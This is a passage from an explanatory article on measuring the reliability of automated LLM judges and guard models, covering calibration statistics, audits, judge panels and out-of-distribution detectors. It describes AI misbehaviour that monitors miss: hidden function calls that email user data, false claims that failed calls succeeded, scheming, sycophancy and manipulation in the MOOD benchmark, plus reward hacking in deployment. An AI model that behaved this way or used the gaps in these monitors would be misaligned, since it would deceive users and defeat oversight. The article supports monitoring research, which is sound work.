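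The limit is looser when judging is much easier than doing the task. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain rises to four. Operators may also gain by choosing which outputs to label. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) reports up to 41% better precision than random sampling when measuring how well a judge agrees with experts.

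The theorem also applies only to averages and does not limit how many individual outputs a check can clear. In the opening example of 10,000 outputs a day, the check saves experts nine in ten of the readings they would otherwise do. If the operator used the same verdicts to estimate average quality, they would help only about as much as having 10% more expert labels.

### Reusing the judge's error rates

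PPI requires fresh labels for every new model or batch of outputs. It would be cheaper to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every later batch. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's approval rate p is

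p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an operator measures a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on a calibration set in which half the outputs are good. The table compares this correction with a PPI estimate that reuses the old calibration labels.

| | True share good | Judge's approval rate | Corrected estimate | PPI with old labels |
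|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Fewer good outputs, same error rates | 25% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Specificity falls to 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

The second row is a label shift. The judge's error rates on good and bad outputs are unchanged, so the correction gives the right answer. PPI subtracts ten percentage points, which was the judge's bias at the old mix of good and bad outputs but is too little for the new one. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration and test sets had different shares of good outputs. Of the five estimators they compared, only the correction remained unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also tested the correction and reported an average bias below 0.007, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 0.14.

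In the third row, the judge has become worse at rejecting bad outputs. The model is no better than before, but its estimated accuracy has risen from 50% to 67%, which the operator could easily take for a real improvement. The old error rates are compatible with any approval rate from 30% to 90%, so an approval rate of 70% doesn't show that they have changed. The correction is also further from the truth than PPI with the old labels, because it divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information and 1 for a perfect judge. The lower it is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

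A judge's error rates can differ between models even on the same questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared across both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

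Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing error rates between them, which requires some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save. Sharing can still give a wrong comparison when the measured difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction put Gemma six to nine points behind, depending on the judge, although the models were practically equal.

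The correction is useful mainly because labels can be reused. With fresh labels, it is often no better than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when it is more precise than averaging the same number of expert labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and just above that level the correction helps only with models that are right about half the time. A judge that is 90% accurate on both good and bad outputs helps with models whose accuracy is between 17% and 83%. If 98% of a service's outputs are good, the judge must be about 98% accurate too. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

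### Failures too rare for the sample

An AI system can score well on average and still have a rare but serious failure. If the failure affects a share r of outputs, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3 ÷ n. Experts who find no failures in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. If they find none in 3,000 cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or ten failures a day in a service with 10,000 daily outputs. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, they would have to read 300,000 outputs without finding a failure.

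The rule assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and that experts recognise a failure when they read one. If they notice only half of the failures, finding none in 3,000 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.2%.

Making failures more frequent on purpose can help evaluators learn more from fewer cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights each answer by how probable it would have been from the original model. This gives the probability of a harmful answer to a particular prompt, but the operator still has to know which prompts users will send.

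Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that once produced a harmless answer might later produce a harmful one. The researchers call a prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Even when these probabilities are low, a harmful answer becomes likely over enough prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

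Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ a + b × ln n

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extend it to larger n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 has a probability above about 1 in 60. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answer, but a large deployment would include prompts that produce one fairly often.

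Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how likely various Claude models were to give dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast within it can still show whether a behaviour is likely to appear at all. Because the line is fitted to ten points, another random test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

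The method extrapolates to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts between them. They point out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model and users may find new uses for it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much such changes matter in practice in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. At OpenAI, they drew a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. They also tested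 prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. On the subset where they could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the chosen prompts 54%. However, the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better overall than assuming they would stay the same, partly because many of them hardly changed.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. ChatGPT users' requests seem to have changed fairly little between releases, but a service that opens to a new group of users can't assume the same. The simulation also can't find extremely rare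 behaviour. The researchers set their detection limit at about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take roughly 100,000 conversations without a case.

### Kinds of case missing from the sample

The methods above start from a failure that someone has thought to look for. An operator may also want to know how often the service will receive a kind of case that the sample doesn't contain. I. J. Good published an estimator for this in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next case is of an unseen kind is

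number of kinds that appear exactly once ÷ number of cases in the sample

The share of sampled cases that are the only one of their kind estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. If one case is removed from the sample, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when it was the only example. Under exchangeability, the next case is in the same position as the removed one, apart from a small difference in sample size. If experts sort 1,000 outputs and find 40 kinds with a single example each, about 4% of future outputs should be of kinds they have not seen.

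*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for independent draws from a single distribution. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 16 percentage points, so it guarantees only that the true figure behind the 4% estimate is at most 20%. With 100,000 cases, the bound is 1.6 points. The estimate is usually much closer to the true figure than these worst-case bounds.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted about 1,500 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting by activity produced 14 kinds, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78. The share of cases in poorly represented kinds rose with each refinement. With still finer kinds, about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026)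 points out a similar effect in text, where a method that groups answers by wording counts paraphrases as separate kinds and produces an estimate that is too high.

The most useful way to divide cases for an automated check would keep the judge's error rate roughly constant within each kind, but nobody knows that division before labelling the cases. If experts had sorted conversations by whether they contained a function call, the false report of a failed call would have been in a large and familiar group. The Good-Turing estimate would have been low, and the guard model would still have missed the failure.

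The estimate also covers only the kinds of mistake that existed when the operator drew the sample. If the company then upgrades its chatbot and the new version makes a new kind of mistake, the operator needs a new sample to find it.

### Auditing what the check clears

Experts already label the outputs that the check escalates, but in the opening example their queue hardly changed while the number of misses nearly tripled. To calculate recall, the operator also needs to know how many of the roughly 9,000 outputs that the check clears each day are bad, and nobody reads those outputs.

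An audit sample fills this gap. A random sample of 300 cleared outputs each day will contain, on average, about 1.7 bad ones before the shift in the opening example and 4.6 after it. With numbers this small, chance matters a great deal. The table uses the Poisson distribution to give the probability of an alarm under a rule based on one day's results and under a rule based on a week's.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
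|---|---|---|
| Expected bad outputs in one day's audit (300) | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Chance of finding 5 or more | 3% | 48% |
| Expected bad outputs in a week's audit (2,100) | 11.7 | 32.1 |
| Chance of finding 20 or more | 2% | 99% |

With the daily rule, the operator has about an even chance of noticing the shift on any day after it happens, and gets roughly one false alarm a month. The weekly rule is much more reliable, but by the end of the first full week after the shift, about 960 bad outputs have reached users, compared with 350 in a normal week. To match the weekly rule's reliability in a single day, experts would need to audit 2,100 outputs a day, twice as many as they read in their ordinary queue.

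Even 300 audits a day add 30% to the experts' reading. Before the shift, experts read about 180 outputs in the audit for each bad one they find, compared with fewer than seven in the queue. The audit is therefore a poor way to catch individual bad outputs, and the operator uses it mainly to estimate how many others the check missed. Each audited output represents about 30 cleared ones, so if experts find 5 bad outputs in a day's audit after the shift, the operator can estimate that the check missed about 150 that day. The queue contained about 152 bad outputs, so the estimated recall is about 50%, close to the true 53%.

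If an audit of 300 outputs finds no bad ones, the rule of three shows only that selective risk is below 1%. Before the shift the true risk is 0.56%, but an audit of this size would find no bad outputs on only about one day in five. On the other days, the operator couldn't use this rule to confirm that the risk is below 1%, even though it is.

PPI helps to the extent that the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts', but the judge approved every output in the audit, so its verdicts don't vary and can't make the audit smaller. The operator could instead use the judge's confidence scores or a second judge. The operator could also sample some cleared outputs more heavily, such as those with lower confidence. The estimate remains unbiased if every cleared output has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the operator weights each sampled output by the inverse of that chance.

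A random audit does include new kinds of case in proportion to their frequency, whether or not anyone has recognised them as new. After the shift, a day's 300 audited outputs include about 15 of the new kind, of which about 3 are bad. An expert who reads them may well notice what they have in common. But 3 bad outputs in 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

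## Experiments on automated judges given unfamiliar outputs

Controlled experiments can estimate a judge's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar outputs before users see them, while an audit finds mistakes only afterward. Researchers keep the judge fixed, change its inputs, and compare its verdicts with an answer key or human labels.

### Newer models' answers and new questions

Singh and colleagues found that judges lose accuracy when the models they evaluate improve. They sampled 20 answers to each question from several open models and marked them against answer keys. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't choose by recognising the better model's style. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and gave it a point only if it chose the right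 answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

The researchers trained three small open models as judges, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a judge to imitate correct verdicts, with explanations that GPT-4o wrote. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The third method combines the two. The table shows the combined method's results on mathematics problems that the judges had not seen in training.

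| Judge | Answers used in training | Score on older models' answers | Score on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | older models' | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | newer models' | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | none | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | older models' | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | newer models' | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | none | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | older models' | 71.4% | 65.2% |
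| | newer models' | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Across all three methods, the judges trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on newer ones, with an average drop of 3.6. The untrained judges dropped by 3.5 points on average, so most of the decline is probably because newer answers are harder to judge, not because the training was outdated. The reverse test gives better evidence that training data matter. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones, even though the untrained judges did better on the older answers.

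Retraining judges from scratch on newer answers raised their scores on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the gain was at most two points. The retrained judges' scores on older answers changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points, so an operator still running older models would lose little by switching to a retrained judge.

Continual training takes less compute than full retraining because it trains the old judge a little more on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on mathematics. It recovered 3.3 of the 7.0 points that full retraining gained for Llama, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral 24B, and nothing for Ministral. They write that the advantage of full retraining largely disappears for Mistral 24B and Ministral, but their raw scores don't support this.

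New problems lowered the trained judges' scores more than new models did. When the problems had not appeared in training, scores were 4.9 points lower on average than on fresh answers to familiar problems, and 10.2 points lower in the worst case. The untrained judges scored almost the same on both sets, so the new problems, which came from the same collection as the old ones, were not much harder. The drop suggests that the trained judges had partly memorised their training problems, and that a test on familiar problems will overstate a judge's accuracy even if all the answers are new. The study did not include problems of a different kind.

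On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than long reasoning, no judge lost more than 1.8 points on newer models' answers. Losses of a few points can matter even though they seem small next to the judges' overall error rates. In the earlier example of a 10% ceiling, a rise of just over two points in selective risk broke the guarantee.

### Outputs from adversarial prompts

Most outputs that safety checks are used on have no answer key, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human ratings of 6,642 outputs. The scale ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and the study counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves, and paid annotators rated the rest. The outputs were responses from four open models to 100 harmful requests. The researchers made each request either plainly or through one of four kinds of adversarial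 prompt. The outputs differed in three ways from the cases on which developers usually validate judges: they came from different models, included text that the adversarial prompts had distorted, and covered different categories of harm.

The researchers then compared the ratings with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many of the accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even on plain requests, accuracy varied widely with the model that answered. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The kind of prompt whose outputs were hardest to judge differed between models.

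A poorly chosen threshold can make a good judge look bad, so the study also reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the kinds of prompt, and moving the threshold would not help where it was 0.48.

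Accuracy also varied by type of harm. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests whose outputs were easiest to judge, average accuracy rose to 70%. They chose those requests because the judges had done well on them, so 70% is probably optimistic for new outputs of the same types.

These figures cover only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because the researchers used it to reduce the number that people had to label. This selection left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, and StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output that remained. The figures therefore don't show that safety judges guess at random on ordinary traffic. The study has no matching set of ordinary outputs, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the shifts and how much from the selection. The raters also counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply,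 even if its instructions would not work, so a judge trained to a different standard would score lower.

The selection resembles one stage of a cascade, where a second judge reads what the first has flagged. Here, a second safety judge would have removed few of the first one's false alarms. False alarms can also distort comparisons. In one case, the kind of prompt that seemed most successful at producing harmful outputs became the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

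### Length, tone, authorship and confidence

A new model may write longer answers or apologise more often without being any better or worse. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that research from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in judges' verdicts to length. They tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on MT-Bench's pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for every judge.

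That is a large improvement, but it was measured under a single set of instructions, on pairs in which length varied naturally. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a more direct test, using answers that the researchers had padded or cut short. Of the five judges tested, two Gemini models and a Llama model tended to prefer longer answers whatever the content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked padding down but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones. A judge that shows no length bias on today's outputs could therefore become too lenient if the chatbot it checks began to pad its answers.

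Tone may matter more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recounts that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reported in 2025 that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with this bias could misjudge an output that apologises and then gives harmful instructions.

Researchers have also worried that judges favour their own writing, which would matter if a company used one model both to write and to check. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a test on a narrative task designed to remove differences in style. Most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the preference disappeared once the study controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Labels naming the author did change the scores, even when the labels were false. Most often, judges raised the score of work labelled as their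 own and lowered the score of work labelled as another's. Operators can avoid this bias by removing the labels. The study does not rule out self-preference in ordinary text, where a judge might recognise its own style.

Kotte's language models were overconfident, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found the same of LLM judges. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Liu and colleagues reported that year that guard models were also overconfident, and more so on adversarial prompts and on responses from different models. An operator can correct overconfidence with labelled cases, but the correction may not suit a new task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies whether such corrections transfer, which it notes earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested.

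### Would a stronger judge be enough?

The judges in the two main experiments are small, and most are old by the standards of 2026. Norman and colleagues' results suggest that stronger judges would avoid many errors, but not all kinds. On JudgeBench, where problems in areas such as mathematics and coding have objectively correct answers, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, they agreed with the labels 83% and 85% of the time, respectively.

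The small gain on MT-Bench may partly reflect disagreement among the experts, which no judge could overcome. Even so, the 85% figure is less impressive after accounting for chance agreement. Norman and colleagues report that the best Cohen's kappa of any judge on MT-Bench was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A judge's performance on one benchmark did not reliably predict its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Newer judges were not always better, since GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had the lowest kappa on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but clearly favoured answers in a particular position, so getting the same verdict twice from a judge is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

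Fixed public benchmarks don't show whether a strong judge keeps its advantage on outputs from later models. Among Singh and colleagues' trained judges, the largest had the highest scores, but its scores did not consistently drop less on newer answers. With the combined training method, they dropped the most. A stronger judge starts from a lower error rate, which is valuable in itself, but that experiment gives no reason to expect it to be less sensitive to distribution shift.

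Replacing the judge also changes the evaluation, even if the outputs stay the same. To test the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, while the newer Gemma was stricter on constructed test cases but less clearly so on the proposals. The newer Mistral was more lenient on average, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Because 93% of the scores were identical, most places in that top group depended on how ties were broken. An operator who upgrades a judge can't assume that the old threshold will have the same effect. Zhang and Yang suggest auditing the new version with about 200 judge calls on known cases before it scores anything important.

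### Panels of judges

If different judges made different mistakes, a majority vote would correct many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes to which a panel of k judges is equivalent is

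effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates as the real ones would be right on about 94% of items. The real panel was right on 72.0%, and its best member on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because an operator may not know in advance which judge is best. A third of the items were the ones people disagreed on most, so some of the "correct" answers are debatable.

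Agreement among the judges was still informative. Accepting only unanimous verdicts on the main task would have given 32% coverage and a selective risk of about 9%, compared with a risk of 28% for accepting every majority verdict. But nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure for ten open judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain away the shared errors.

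*A Coin Flip for Safety* introduced a distribution shift, which neither of the earlier studies did. On several types of harmful request, its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their averaged scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings either. Three of the four judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. A panel of these judges would therefore have returned many wrong verdicts with apparent confidence.

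### Choosing judges case by case

A panel might do better if it included only the judges likely to be right about the case at hand. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a system called LLM Jury-on-Demand to do this. For each of ten judges, they trained a small model to predict from features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, whether the judge's score would match a human expert's. For each new case, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability.

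The researchers measured agreement with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When scoring whether a chatbot's answer was supported by the documents it had retrieved, Jury-on-Demand, a trained system, reached a tau of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. Much of the advantage over the plain average came from leaving out weak judges, since averaging only the best three to six gave 0.65. On another task, scoring the completeness of summaries, averaging the best four did at least as well as Jury-on-Demand.

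Those tests used new cases from familiar datasets. To test performance under shift, the researchers left one dataset at a time out of the training data. Jury-on-Demand beat a fixed panel on six of the seven left-out datasets, by 0.03 to 0.10. On the seventh, SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, it scored 0.63 and the fixed panel scored 0.68. On the other six, it beat the best single judge for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, by only 0.01 to 0.03.

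Selecting judges can't help when every available judge is unreliable. All the judges examined did worse on longer answers, and so did the jury. The predictors tended to give lower reliability scores when the jury failed, so an operator could send low-scoring cases to an expert. But their AUROC for predicting whether a judge would match the human score was mostly between 0.63 and 0.78 on familiar datasets, which would leave many errors undetected.

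### Where the damage is greatest

The shifts can't be ranked exactly because the studies differ in their labels and scoring, but adversarially prompted outputs have produced the worst results so far. Some judges did no better than chance on these outputs when another judge had flagged them. Singh and colleagues' judges lost only a few points when the model being judged changed, but the effect was much larger for one judge in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.

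Researchers have done much less to test judges on new kinds of work. The seven datasets left out of Jury-on-Demand's training still contained summaries and document-based answers, and Singh and colleagues' new questions came from the same collections as the old ones. Feng and colleagues have tested guard models on unfamiliar kinds of failure, but none of the experiments above uses expert labels to test whether a judge tuned on short answers can assess a long research report or a record of an AI agent's actions. None follows a single judge through months of live traffic, when users, models and policies may all change together. Researchers have studied concept shift even less. To measure it, they would need experts to relabel the same outputs under a changed policy.

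## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and outputs

In the opening example, misses fell from about 138 a day to 48 when the operator recognised every case of the new kind and sent it to an expert. An OOD detector tries to pick out such cases one at a time, without labels for them, and the operator escalates those that score above a threshold. This only helps if the scores are high for cases that the automated judge gets wrong. (Other methods watch a whole stream of cases for signs of change.)

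### How detectors score a case

The simplest detector treats a case as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is low. A cascade that routes by confidence already does this, and both fail when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input. A two-class classifier typically converts a raw score s into the probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. An unfamiliar input can have unusually large feature values that push s far from zero, which makes the classifier more confident than it is about ordinary inputs.

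A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) much as a classifier chooses a class, so researchers can use the same score on text. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could detect wrong answers to reasoning problems. The score's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.74 on three benchmarks with Llama 3.2 3B, but about 0.50, no better than chance, on the same benchmarks with Qwen 2.5 7B.

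Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. To build a detector, developers train a model on familiar texts and treat high perplexity as a sign that a text is unfamiliar. However, a model's outputs can have low perplexity even when its inputs are unfamiliar. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. When the model summarised articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the perplexity of its summaries detected the unfamiliar articles with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that the model produced stock sentences, which are easy to predict. Earlier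 researchers had seen such a model respond to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted".

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case's internal activations are from those of familiar cases. If z is the list of activations for the new case, μ the average for familiar cases and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Mahalanobis distance uses it to give more weight to deviations in directions where familiar cases vary little. Suppose familiar cases have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A case 10 units from the average in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a case 5 units away in the second has a distance of 5. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026)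 found that Mahalanobis distance separated embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for ordinary distance.

Mahalanobis distance treats familiar cases as a single cluster. If they actually form two separate groups, such as medical questions and computer code, a strange case halfway between them can be close to the average and get a low score. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far a case is from the closest familiar examples, or from the k-th closest. But the operator has to store and search the familiar examples, and a threshold that suits a well-covered topic may flag ordinary cases on a topic with few examples. Neither method is consistently better. Over the four unfamiliar datasets in Hofmann and colleagues' summarisation test, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on inputs, compared with 0.80 for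 nearest-neighbour distance. On outputs, the averages were 0.86 and 0.88.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models trained for the same task. If they give similar scores to familiar cases but different scores to unfamiliar ones, the operator can escalate the cases where they differ. The method fails when all the models have learned the same misleading rule from the same data, because they then agree on a wrong verdict, as Kohli's panels of judges often did.

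### The MOOD benchmark

Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers have already trained them on a very large collection of known ones. If researchers found new failures, the developers would probably train the next version on those too. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues released Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark that avoids this problem with a restricted training set. Researchers train their own guard models and detectors on this set, then test them on seven kinds of failure that it leaves out.

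The training set for guard models has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset. One LLM wrote answers at various levels of harmfulness, and another scored them so that the researchers could divide them into safe and unsafe. The perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors learn only from the safe conversations.

Four of the held-out failures involve unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance by encoding it
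- function calls that fail or use a nonexistent function, after which the assistant claims success
- hidden function calls, such as emailing a user's data to someone else while checking whether 17 is a prime number
- code with security flaws.

The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar answers. The assistant plans harm in its written reasoning (scheming), flatters the user instead of telling the truth (sycophancy), or subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour (controlling). To check whether these failures were absent from the guard model's training data, Feng and colleagues had an LLM look for each one in a sample of the training conversations. It reported matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of them, depending on the failure, but the researchers attribute most of these matches to the LLM's mistakes.

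They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would be flagged, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set. To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no unfamiliar examples for tuning. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

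| Kind of conversation | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Failed or missing functions | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
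| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without the first row | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model catches alone. On the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, recall rises from about 31% to 39%. Nearly all the improvement is on failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. Insecure code and both kinds of deception about function calls remain almost undetected.

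The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, no detector raised the guard model's average recall by more than about two points. At 2%, the guard model alone reached 44.1%, so an operator could get most of the two detectors' benefit without them by accepting twice as many false alarms. But adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 56.3%, so detectors may be more useful to operators who can handle more reviews.

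A small guard model with detectors can match a much larger one while using less compute. With both detectors, a Qwen 2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detector. Larger models did not always do better, as Gemma's recall with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. The researchers suspect the training settings did not suit the larger model.

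Feng and colleagues also tried models that read a set of written rules and scored each conversation from 0 to 100. The Gemma 2 9B version had an average recall of 18.2%, and the other five models had a recall of zero. These models occasionally gave very bad scores to safe conversations. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible score, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding the permitted false positive rate.

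### Short anomalies and shared errors

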